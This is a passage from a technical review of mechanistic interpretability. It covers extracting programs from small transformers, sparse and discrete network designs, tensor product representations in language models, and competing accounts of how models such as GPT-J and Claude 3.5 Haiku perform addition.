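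The link between generalising and being decompilable also weakens when the comparison includes networks with different random starting weights. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. One task interleaves three strings and asks for the more common bit in each, and two of its networks could be decompiled although none generalised. Another task is to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice. All ten networks generalised on it, but only seven could be decompiled. Different networks for the same task often gave similar programs, and all ten networks trained to find the most frequent character gave the same program.

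An extracted program can also become outdated if the network is trained further. On the task of copying strings without repeated pairs, an earlier version of a network yielded a simpler program than a later version, although both copied almost perfectly. Anyone extracting a rule should therefore work from the version that will be in use.

Decompilation does not reduce a network's performance, because the original network stays in use. Its main limitation is that it works only on small transformers trained for one task, with a separate learned vector for each position. Most current language models encode positions differently. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be expressible as a simple program, given the variety of its training data. They suggest that it might still contain short programs for particular tasks.

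### Networks designed for extraction

Researchers can also design networks from the start to be easier to turn into programs. In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced Transformer Programs, a kind of transformer that can be converted directly into a program after training. Each operation writes its result to a separate place instead of adding it to a shared vector, and training pushes the network towards definite choices of which values to read. The conversion is faithful by design, but the variables usually have to take values from a fixed, finite set, so the networks are unsuitable for continuous quantities such as speed.

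Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, removed this restriction with the Discrete Transformer, whose internal state is a list of ordinary numbers. An attention head can only choose one position and copy a number from it. A small MLP usually takes two numbers from the list and returns one. Each result goes to the end of the list, and the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list.

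Hard choices are difficult to train, since a small change in a weight usually leaves them unchanged. The network therefore starts with mixtures of several possible inputs, and training gradually makes it settle on one. Zhang and colleagues then extract a program in three steps:

1. They test whether each attention head follows a simple pattern, such as always looking one place back or choosing the largest of the last few numbers.
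2. They use symbolic regression to find a formula for each small MLP.
3. Starting from the output, they ignore numbers with very small weights and replace each remaining one with its formula, until only the original inputs are left.

One network had to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits was 1, and 0 otherwise. If x is the current bit and y is the previous one, the extracted program first calculates v = 3.57(y − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61. It then returns −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17y, where two terms in y have been combined. Multiplying this out gives approximately x + y − 2xy, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ. The raw program is accurate, but it is hard to read until the algebra is simplified.

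Zhang and colleagues compared their method with MIPS, which Michaud and colleagues introduced in 2024 for recurrent networks. MIPS approximates the network's internal state with whole numbers, then uses symbolic regression to find formulas for how the state changes. It works well for counting and logic but not for quantities that vary continuously.

| Tasks | Number | Solved perfectly by MIPS | Solved perfectly by the Discrete Transformer |
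|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers and logic | 24 | 21 | 20 |
| Continuous quantities | 5 | Not applicable | Small errors on all five |

The two methods did about equally well on the shared tasks. The Discrete Transformer program for adding binary numbers was 99% accurate, while MIPS solved that task perfectly. Neither method recovered a perfect rule for balanced brackets, division by three or motion in a magnetic field. The choice of tasks probably favours the Discrete Transformer somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues left out MIPS tasks whose rules their symbolic regression could not express, such as recognising palindromes.

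The Discrete Transformer even solved parity, but it could use its own earlier outputs, so it only had to combine the most recent one with the next bit.

The extracted program also depends on the network's design, because more than one program can solve the same task correctly. For example, to find the larger of two numbers x and y, the network normally learned the formula y + ReLU(x − y), but without its MLPs it used attention to copy the larger number.

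These networks are easier to read because they can do less. Each attention head collects only one number, so combining information from many positions can require more layers as the input grows. Zhang and colleagues tested only small networks, mostly on sequences of ten numbers. Making a network larger than necessary could lengthen its program, because several parts learned to do the same thing. In one case, penalising unnecessary weights in the output layer cut the program from 78 lines to 22 with little loss of accuracy.

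### Networks with few connections

Weight-sparse transformers keep the vectors and layers of an ordinary transformer but have very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such networks at OpenAI to predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest networks. Each part can exchange information with only a few others, which makes it difficult to spread one property over many parts.

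They then isolated the circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it when they froze everything else at its average value. When sparse and ordinary networks predicted code equally well, the circuits in the sparse ones were about 16 times smaller. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

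One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to end a piece of text in the code. Its first layer detects the opening mark and records its type. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the current position, where the network writes the matching mark. The circuit has just 12 parts and nine connections.

Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two, depending on whether it is nested inside another list. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. This resembles the bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted, but the circuit does not correct for length.

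As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten tokens gives an average of 0.2, so the circuit correctly predicts two closing brackets. If the list has 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the circuit wrongly predicts one. Gao and colleagues found this kind of error when they tested the complete network on long lists. They could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list. The circuit is therefore a heuristic, and knowing how it works let them predict inputs on which it would fail. Ordinary networks of similar ability also made errors on long lists, so the weakness was not specific to sparse networks.

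Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks, though more readable, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary networks of similar ability. They could not keep the networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and think such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Even for simple tasks, analysing one circuit took a researcher about a day. In more complicated circuits, some parts still served several purposes.

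A circuit for one choice also describes only a small part of what the network does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) instead examined single weights and found that a substantial share of the non-zero ones could be explained individually, unlike in an ordinary network. This might eventually let researchers understand a sparse network without choosing tasks first, but explaining many weights does not by itself produce a program for the whole network.

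Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse networks to explain an existing ordinary network. They trained a sparse network together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the two networks' representations. When they changed the type of quotation mark represented in the sparse network and transferred the change across a bridge, the ordinary network became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. Bridges avoid the inefficiency of using a sparse network in practice, but someone still has to train one. These two tests also involved ordinary networks with only four layers.

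## Finding symbolic structure in a network's vectors

The programs that researchers have recovered from small transformers work on symbols in specific positions. A network contains only vectors, so it must use them to record which symbol is where. Suppose it represents "cats" as (1, 0) and "dogs" as (0, 1), and represents a sentence by adding the vectors of its words. Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" are both represented by (1, 1) plus the vector for "chase", and the word order is lost. The problem of recording which word fills which position is called the binding problem.

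In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) proposed the tensor product representation, which treats a structure as a set of elements, called fillers, that each occupy a position, called a role. Each filler and each role has a vector. Multiplying every number in a filler's vector by every number in its role's vector gives a matrix that binds the two. The sum of these matrices represents the whole structure.

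Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). In the table, a slash separates the two rows of a matrix. The table omits the verb because the verb adds the same matrix to both sentences.

| Sentence | Subject | Object | Sum of the matrices | Plain sum of the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 1 0 / 0 0 | 0 0 / 0 1 | 1 0 / 0 1 | (1, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | 0 0 / 1 0 | 0 1 / 0 0 | 0 1 / 1 0 | (1, 1) |

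The two sentences have different codes because the network multiplies each word vector by its role vector. If it only added the role vectors to the word vectors, both sentences would have the same total.

Multiplying the matrix by the subject vector, (1, 0), recovers the subject. The first matrix gives (1, 0), which is "cats", and the second gives (0, 1), which is "dogs".

Reading out a word is harder when the role vectors overlap. If the object role is (0.6, 0.8) instead, the matrix for "cats chase dogs" has the rows 1 0 and 0.6 0.8. Multiplying it by the subject vector gives (1, 0.6), a mixture of "cats" and "dogs". Multiplying it by (1, −0.75) gives (1, 0), the vector for "cats", because (1, −0.75) cancels whatever is bound to the object role. Smolensky proved that such a vector exists for every role if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted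 sum of the others. Linear independence requires the role vectors to have at least as many dimensions as there are roles.

### Fodor's rejoinder

Smolensky writes that this work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematicity. Tensor products link "John loves Mary" with "Mary loves John" because both sentences use the same word vectors and role vectors.

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) rejected this solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. According to Hadley, a critic of both sides' claims, their argument rests on a principle of nomological necessity, or what must happen by law. Fodor and McLaughlin wanted a theory under which anyone who can think one of the two thoughts must also be able to think the other. A network that can encode structure need not do so, since another network of the same design might encode some sentences with tensor products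 and others in an unrelated way. Hadley doubted that any existing network would fare better against this argument than Smolensky's.

The dispute continued. *On being systematically connectionist* reported in the 1990s that no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print, and McLaughlin (2009) still defended the challenge in *Systematicity redux*.

Researchers can test whether trained networks actually encode structure in this way. In 1990, Smolensky thought the learning methods of the time were too weak for networks to discover representations of language by themselves. He added that if networks ever did, someone would still have to explain how the representations worked.

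### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and colleagues (2026) looked for tensor products in networks not designed to use them. Their method, DISCOVER, goes back to *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), which applied it to recurrent networks.

One of their examples is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters. Its first half, the encoder, turns the list into a single vector, and its second half, the decoder, writes the reversed list from that vector. The researchers first choose a set of roles, such as "first letter" and "second letter". They then assume that the vector E for any list has the form

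E ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is the vector of the i-th letter, rᵢ is the vector of its role and ⊗ is the multiplication described above. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result, since the network may use different coordinates. Training sets all these numbers so that the formula comes as close as possible to the encoder's vectors. Finally, the researchers give the decoder the formula's vector instead of the encoder's and count how often the whole output is correct.

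The fit can fail because the formula is restrictive. If the roles are positions from the left, for example, the vector for QMZ minus the vector for QS plus the vector for VS has to equal the vector for VMZ. A network that stores letters by their distance from the end does not satisfy this equation. When McCoy and colleagues described the reversing network with positions from the left, the decoder did poorly. It did almost as well with positions from the right as with the encoder's own vectors. It got at least 99.98% of lists right in each of ten training runs when the roles combined both positions, such as "second from the left and third from the right".

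They repeated the test on three tasks (copying a list of letters, reversing it, and alternating letters from its two ends) with four kinds of network: simple feedforward networks, recurrent networks, ordinary transformers, and transformers whose decoder could see only one vector. The restricted transformer is a more informative test than the ordinary one, which can store each letter in its own vector and so does not have to bind several letters together. With the two-sided roles, average accuracy was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3% for the restricted transformer that reversed lists.

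When the formula gave every letter the same role, it recorded which letters were present but not their order, and its accuracy was poor on all three tasks. This version was much more accurate for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter. These networks had mostly not learned to represent order, which suggests that the structure comes from what the task requires.

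### Seven language models and four domains

A language model produces a vector for every token at every layer, so there is no single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the full stop's vector might serve as one, since the full stop is the first token at which the model has access to the whole sentence. They examined seven open models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b, at five layers each. For each layer, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from the full stop's vector.

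This decoder made no errors on sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", whether it was given the models' own vectors or the formula's. It usually recovered more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns word for word from the models' own vectors, and it did about as well with vectors from the formula with two-sided positions.

For longer sentences with varied grammar, the decoder unexpectedly did better on the formula's imitations than on the real vectors at the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, reconstructing 96% of sentences rather than 71%. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model contains a noisy version of the structure and that the formula removes the noise. This is plausible, since the decoder was trained only on real vectors. But the formula receives the words and their positions directly, so the 96% does not measure how much of this information the model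 had stored.

These tests also leave open whether the language models use the structure, because a newly trained decoder did the reading. The researchers therefore replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS-20b while it worked on six tasks in four domains:

- **Arithmetic:** calculations such as 7 + −6 × 3
- **Logic:** choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises
- **Code:** predicting what a short Python function returns
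- **Language:** making a sentence passive, putting it in the present tense, or turning it into a question

They replaced the vectors of all input tokens that varied between examples, at all 25 layers. In the best formula, each token's vector also encoded the tokens before it, with roles designed for the task. In "The spy helped the poet", for instance, the vector of "helped" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, seen from the verb". With this formula, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task. Formulas in which each vector encoded only its own token did worse.

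These scores measure the altered model's accuracy rather than its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original model. The two measures differ little on tasks that GPT-OSS nearly always gets right. But on the logic task GPT-OSS normally scores only 76%, so the altered model could reach a similar score while making different mistakes.

The formula describes the structure of the input vectors. For 7 + −6 × 3, it represents a 7 in the first place and a negated 6 in the second, but it does not multiply 6 by 3. GPT-OSS still did that with its own weights when it wrote the answer. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the finished vectors have this form, not that the model computes tensor products to build them. A rule in the sense of the extracted programs would also have to include the procedure.

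### Moving an adjective

Because the formula is a sum, one part can be replaced without changing the others. To turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists", the researchers edited the model's own vectors. They subtracted the matrix product for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the one for "polite" as an adjective of the subject, each transformed by W, then let the model continue. If the vectors have this structure, the model should behave as if it had been given the second sentence.

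It usually did. These are some of the results for GPT-OSS, with 100 examples for each kind of change:

| Change to the representation | Output as intended |
|---|---|
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
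| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Average over all 31 kinds of change | 90.3% |

Moving a word requires changing the vectors of many tokens. When the researchers edited only the word's own vectors, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word worked much less often. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mainly in that word's own vectors, and its position in the structure across the vectors of many tokens.

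The edits might have changed only a word's place in the sequence, not its grammatical role. To check this, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of sentences such as these:

- The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian.

Moving "popular" to "librarian" shifts it from fifth to eighth place in both sentences. In the first, "popular" then describes the object of the verb, while in the second it becomes part of a phrase that describes the object. If only word order mattered, the edit made for one sentence would work on the other. Edits worked 94% to 100% of the time on the sentences they were made for. On the other sentence of the pair, they worked at most 7% of the time when the descriptions were prepositional phrases, as here, but up to 61% of the time when the descriptions were relative clauses. Grammatical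 role clearly matters, though some of the edits may also have relied on word order.

### Word-role pairs left out of the fit

A good fit alone does not prove that a network combines words with roles. The network could have an unrelated vector for each pair, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object", and with enough dimensions the formula can fit those vectors too. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial encoder that had a random vector for every pair of letter and position, which the formula matched almost perfectly.

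Leaving some word-role pairs out when fitting the formula can distinguish the two possibilities. If a network combines words and roles systematically, the formula can predict the vector for "scientist as subject" from the vectors for "scientist" in other roles and for other subjects. If each pair has its own unrelated vector, the other pairs don't help predict the missing one. The formula failed completely on missing pairs for the artificial encoder with random vectors, but succeeded for one built from tensor products.

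The researchers compared the results with a demanding baseline, a decoder that knows which words are left over when n pairs in an example are missing but places them at random. It succeeds with probability 1/n!, which is 50% for two pairs and 17% for three. The formula clearly beat this baseline for almost all the letter networks and for all seven language models, except at some of the language models' first layers. In GPT-OSS, it beat the baseline on every task except arithmetic.

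These results often depended on a penalty that pushes the formula to use fewer dimensions, which makes it harder to give each pair a separate vector. For GPT-OSS, accuracy with two missing pairs was:

| Task | Without the penalty | With the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Logic | 79% | 94% |
| Code | 93% | 100% |
| Each of the three language tasks | 100% | 100% |

For the full stops of three language models, the penalty raised accuracy with five missing pairs from 0% to between 86% and 90%. The researchers used these examples to choose the strength of the penalty, so the figures may be slightly too high, but the comparison with the baseline used other pairs. A penalty cannot create a regularity that the network's vectors lack, so needing one does not make the result an artefact. Without the penalty, however, a formula could fit the familiar pairs very well and still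 be useless for new ones.

Arithmetic is the real exception. The fit on familiar pairs was good and the edits worked, but the 43% result is below the 50% expected from placing the numbers at random. The evidence therefore does not rule out that the network uses a separate vector for each number in each place.

### How much depends on the choice of roles

Researchers have to propose the roles for DISCOVER, and for GPT-OSS they wrote a separate procedure for each task to assign them. In arithmetic, a role can be as specific as "the second number, negated, in an expression that so far contains a plus sign". People therefore do much of the analysis when they specify the roles. Soulos and colleagues had shown in 2020 that a program can learn the roles, but McCoy and colleagues chose not to do this so that they could concentrate on how networks represent roles that are already understood.

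The number of roles does not explain most of the results, although more roles mean more adjustable numbers, which alone could improve a fit. For the letter networks, the 21 two-sided positions always did better than 729 roles based on each letter's neighbours. For lists of nouns, 12 positions did better than 301 roles based on the preceding word. The comparison is less clear for GPT-OSS, where the task-specific roles outnumbered the two-sided positions in five of the six tasks. On the language tasks, the task-specific roles were only slightly more accurate, so the evidence that grammatical roles matter there comes mainly from the edits.

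A successful fit also does not identify the roles that a network uses. A formula with two-sided positions can fit a network that only encodes position from the left, because the formula can ignore the position counted from the right. Finding the network's own roles would require removing distinctions between roles one at a time until accuracy fell, which McCoy and colleagues did not do.

The method also cannot distinguish tensor products from several rival accounts of binding. Holographic reduced representations, for example, compress the products into a vector no longer than the original ones. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major accounts of this kind are special cases of their formula, so a good fit supports all of them. A good fit is still stronger evidence than a probe provides, because a probe extracts one property from a vector and may leave out most of what the vector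 contains. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses probes to study the same kind of structure in transformers.

Researchers also disagree about what such structure would mean. *Connectionism and the language of thought* describes Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma that networks without structured representations can only associate, while networks with them merely implement a symbolic theory. McCoy and colleagues defend a middle position, that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly being them. They cite the 90.3% success rate of the edits as evidence. But edits could also fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or fitted the formula imperfectly, so this figure is weak evidence of how exact the network's own structure is.

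### Why structured vectors do not guarantee new combinations

Networks do badly on new combinations of words and roles, which is surprising if they represent the two separately. In COGS, for instance, a network that has seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often makes mistakes when the word appears as an object. The success on missing pairs does not contradict this, because McCoy and colleagues left those pairs out only when fitting the formula, not when training the networks.

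Their proposed explanation is that a network may develop structured vectors only for combinations that occur in its training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early method that gives each word a vector from a lookup table. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". But if "queen" never occurred in training, its vector would keep its random starting value and the relation would not hold. The regularity comes from training on all four words, and the lookup table has no way to extend it to a word that was not in the training data.

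This is an argument that the combination is possible, and McCoy and colleagues have not tested whether it happens in transformers. A network might also produce a suitable vector for "hedgehog as object" and then fail because its later layers have never had to use one. Researchers could separate the two explanations by withholding some pairs from the network's training, fitting the formula to the remaining pairs, and comparing its prediction for a withheld pair with the network's vector. If the vectors differ, replacing the network's vector with the predicted one should repair the output under the first explanation but not under the second.

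Neither explanation answers Fodor and McLaughlin's objection. The experiments are good evidence that many networks learn structured representations when their tasks require them, which is much more than Smolensky could show in 1990. But they do not show that a network must extend the structure to every combination of its parts, and the errors on COGS and SCAN show that many networks do not behave as if they extend it this way.

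## Extracting rules from large language models

The decompiler that Huang and colleagues used on small transformers would have to start from a far longer program if it were applied to a language model. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so its full program would have about 190 quadrillion variables. Even after pruning, many of the remaining variables would need an entry for each of about 50,000 tokens.

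A readable rule for a language model has to use broader variables, such as "Canadian city", and superposition makes these hard to find. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) point out in *Unboxing the Black Box* that this undermines attempts to explain a network neuron by neuron.

A language model does many tasks with one set of weights, and a part that matters for one task may be irrelevant to another. Nikankin and colleagues found that even the four basic arithmetic operations rely on partly different neurons. About 45% of the most important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation.

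Researchers usually study one task in one wording. Nikankin and colleagues used questions of exactly four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =". The model might subtract differently in a word problem, so a circuit found this way may not explain subtraction in general.

### Attention features as lists of rules

Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each of a model's vectors as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They usually work out what a feature means by reading texts that activate it. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to replace this reading with explicit rules for GPT-2 small.

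For each attention head, they trained a dictionary of 2,048 output features. They took the input features from an existing dictionary of 24,576. Two scores, both calculated from the head's weights, connect a pair of input features, q and k, with an output feature:

attention score = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

value score = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

Here d_q and d_k are the directions of the two input features, u is the direction of the output feature, and W_Q, W_K and W_V are the head's weight matrices. The attention score measures how strongly a position with feature q attends to an earlier position with feature k. The value score measures how much k then promotes the output feature. If both scores are high, they give a skip-gram rule, in which the output feature becomes active when k occurs and q follows at any distance. One example in the paper is "[Canadian city] ... speaks → English".

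An absence rule describes something that prevents a feature from becoming active. For example, "[Montreal] ... speaks" should not lead to "English". In GPT-2 small, one feature marks the ends of web addresses, and its main rule is "://" followed by "com". The word "twitter" suppresses this feature, even though its value score is only −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", because "com" attends more strongly to "twitter" than to "://". Attention weights add up to 1, so this leaves less attention for "://". Someone who read only texts in which the feature was active would probably miss this rule, because "twitter" would rarely appear in them.

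In a counting rule, the result depends on how often something occurs. For example, one first-layer feature tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times. Friedman and colleagues found only a few such examples.

With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million possible pairs for each output feature. To reduce this number, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 features k with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 features q with the highest attention scores. They then ranked these 10,000 pairs, either by the scores alone or by each pair's influence on the output feature in sample texts. The extracted description predicts that the output feature is active if any selected pair occurs.

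About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Sometimes a single rule, such as "If" followed by "then", covered most cases. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fitted them less well. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the input dictionary may divide the vectors in the wrong way. Later layers also work on the results of earlier ones, so a rule stated in words would have to include the earlier rules.

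The test seldom catches a rule that is too broad, because it compares the texts in which a feature is most active with random texts in which it is inactive, and the random texts rarely resemble the first group. The simple rules also leave out many exceptions. The paper gives the share of first-layer features with an absence rule as over a quarter in one place and over a third in another, and the share is higher in later layers. When the researchers added one to four copies of a suppressing word to a text, the feature became weaker with each copy.

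A list of a hundred rules for one feature is still a rule, but it resembles a lookup table with broad entries rather than a short program. Each skip-gram rule covers only its own pair of features, whereas the four-line program for matching brackets covers strings of any length. Nobody can predict the hundredth rule from the other 99, and deleting one rule affects only the cases it covers.

The complete list would also be very long. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads with 2,048 features each, so 100 rules per feature would come to almost 30 million rules. The whole model has about 124 million weights, and the list would not cover its MLP layers.

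### Three accounts of addition

Arithmetic is a useful test because people know the correct rule and can compare a model's method with it. Nikankin and colleagues explain the arithmetic of four models as a collection of heuristics. They found the relevant parts by replacing one part's output with its output for a different question, then measuring how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer.

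When the researchers kept this circuit and set everything else to its average value, the score of the correct answer stayed at 96% of its normal level. This result locates the calculation but doesn't explain how it works, because the circuit still contains whole MLP layers. The evidence for heuristics comes from the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. An automatic procedure matched 91% of them to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a result in a certain range. A match required an overlap of only 60% between the questions that activated the neuron and those that fitted the pattern.

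Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on questions that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy on other questions fell less. The questions that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so its errors did not come from a shortage of heuristics. The matching neurons just gave the correct answer slightly less support when the model was wrong.

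Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose instead that language models add angles, as the small networks for modular addition do. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, the models represent each number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

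Suppose that, for 36 + 59, each circle scores a possible answer by the cosine of its angle from 95, and that all four circles count equally:

| Possible answer | Every 100 | Every 10 | Every 5 | Every 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **95** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **4.00** |
| 94 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.81 |
| 45 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
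| 195 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The three fast circles determine the last digit, and the slow circle gives the approximate size. The numbers 95 and 195 fall at the same points on all the circles but at different points on the line.

To test this account, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum given to GPT-J, then replaced the new number's vector with one calculated for the original number from the line and circles. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, about 86% of the 8.34 gained by using the model's own vector for the original number. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09.

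When GPT-J adds two numbers, attention heads in the middle layers move both numbers to the last position, MLPs 14 to 18 build a representation of the sum, and later MLPs turn that representation into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark also replaced the inputs of 4,587 important neurons with formulas made of linear and cosine terms. The model then performed about 75% as well as it did with those neurons' real inputs.

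The formulas have 27 adjustable numbers each, about 124,000 in all, which is far more than the 10,000 answers they help to produce. The fit is good evidence that the neurons use the circles, but the formulas are not a compact rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the step that combines the angles of the two numbers into the angle of their sum. They suspect that it uses the standard trigonometric identities.

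The third account, from Anthropic, concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, which produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLPs, made of features that are more readable than neurons. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. They then run the prompt, keep the attention weights fixed and add correction terms wherever the replacement differs from the model. With the attention weights and correction terms fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, and each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph. Finally, a program removes the weakest parts, and people group and label the rest.

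Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report that the graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, going from a feature for adding something near 57 to one for adding numbers near 36 and 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, going from a feature for a number ending in 9 to one for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, and then to one for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

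Combining an estimate with the right last digit works only if the estimate is within five of the correct answer. Otherwise, the nearest number with that last digit is wrong by at least ten. The school method avoids this error because it uses exact carries between columns instead of an estimate.

The researchers asked the model to answer the same sum in one word and then describe how it had reached the answer. Its reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The graph for this answer, however, contained the same features as before and no sign of the school method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and that its method of adding developed separately. Asking a model to describe its method is therefore not a reliable way to extract a rule.

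| Study | Models | Questions | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Four operations | Circuit keeps 96% of the correct answer's score; 91% of top neurons match a pattern |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Sums of numbers up to 99 | Formulas for neurons give about 75% of performance |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Mainly 36 + 59 | No figure for addition |

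These percentages measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the accounts. They do not measure fidelity either. The main interventions in the first two studies used only questions the models answered correctly, although GPT-J gets about a fifth of the sums wrong.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The first two studies both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models does not explain their different conclusions. The studies started from different parts of the same process. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 looks like a heuristic when viewed alone, but it could get its information from the circle that repeats every ten numbers. Similarly, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could use the line and the slow circle.

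Ameisen and colleagues compared their results with both earlier accounts and found a large overlap. Several of their features are heuristics like those Nikankin and colleagues describe, and the two paths resemble precise and approximate versions of addition by angles. However, some important features respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and cosines do not describe these well. Angles therefore probably explain much but not all of the process.

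The remaining disagreement is about whether the parts amount to an algorithm, as Kantamneni and Tegmark think but Nikankin and colleagues do not. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last layers, which fits a set of cooperating heuristics better than a program that calculates one result step by step. In GPT-J, the representation of the sum appears earlier, but the evidence for an algorithm will be incomplete until someone isolates the step that produces this representation.

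None of the three accounts would apply to long numbers. The models in the first two studies read each test number as a single token, so they never had to calculate digit by digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that a model such as Gemma 2 9B, which reads every digit separately, must use additional steps.

The model does reuse one part of its addition mechanism outside arithmetic problems. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also became active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

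### Immature tools or knowledge without short rules

Some of the difficulty comes from the tools. The best replacement model for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in only 50% of cases, in a test that left out the easiest predictions. Larger replacements did better. Attribution graphs show what information attention moved, but not why the model attended to a particular place. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

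Better tools can also shorten an explanation. For a prompt asking which country goes with Copenhagen, as Croatia goes with Zagreb, an older method showed a chain of seven steps through features that all represented Copenhagen. The newer method merged the repeated steps. But the original model may carry out each of these steps, in which case the shorter graph describes the replacement model better than the original.

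*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reviews research with an emphasis on 2025 and 2026, and describes a cycle in which researchers divide a network into parts, propose what each part does and test the proposal. Automation of this cycle is progressing unevenly. Programs such as Automated Circuit Discovery help to find the parts, and Friedman and colleagues automated some of the work of describing them, but people still have to interpret most features in an attribution graph.

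The models in the arithmetic studies all date from 2024 or earlier. Whether the results apply to newer models depends partly on whether similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits, which Sawant and Krejčí call the universality hypothesis. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the same representation of numbers in three models, which gives the hypothesis some support. But that representation explained less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, and small networks trained on modular addition can learn different methods.

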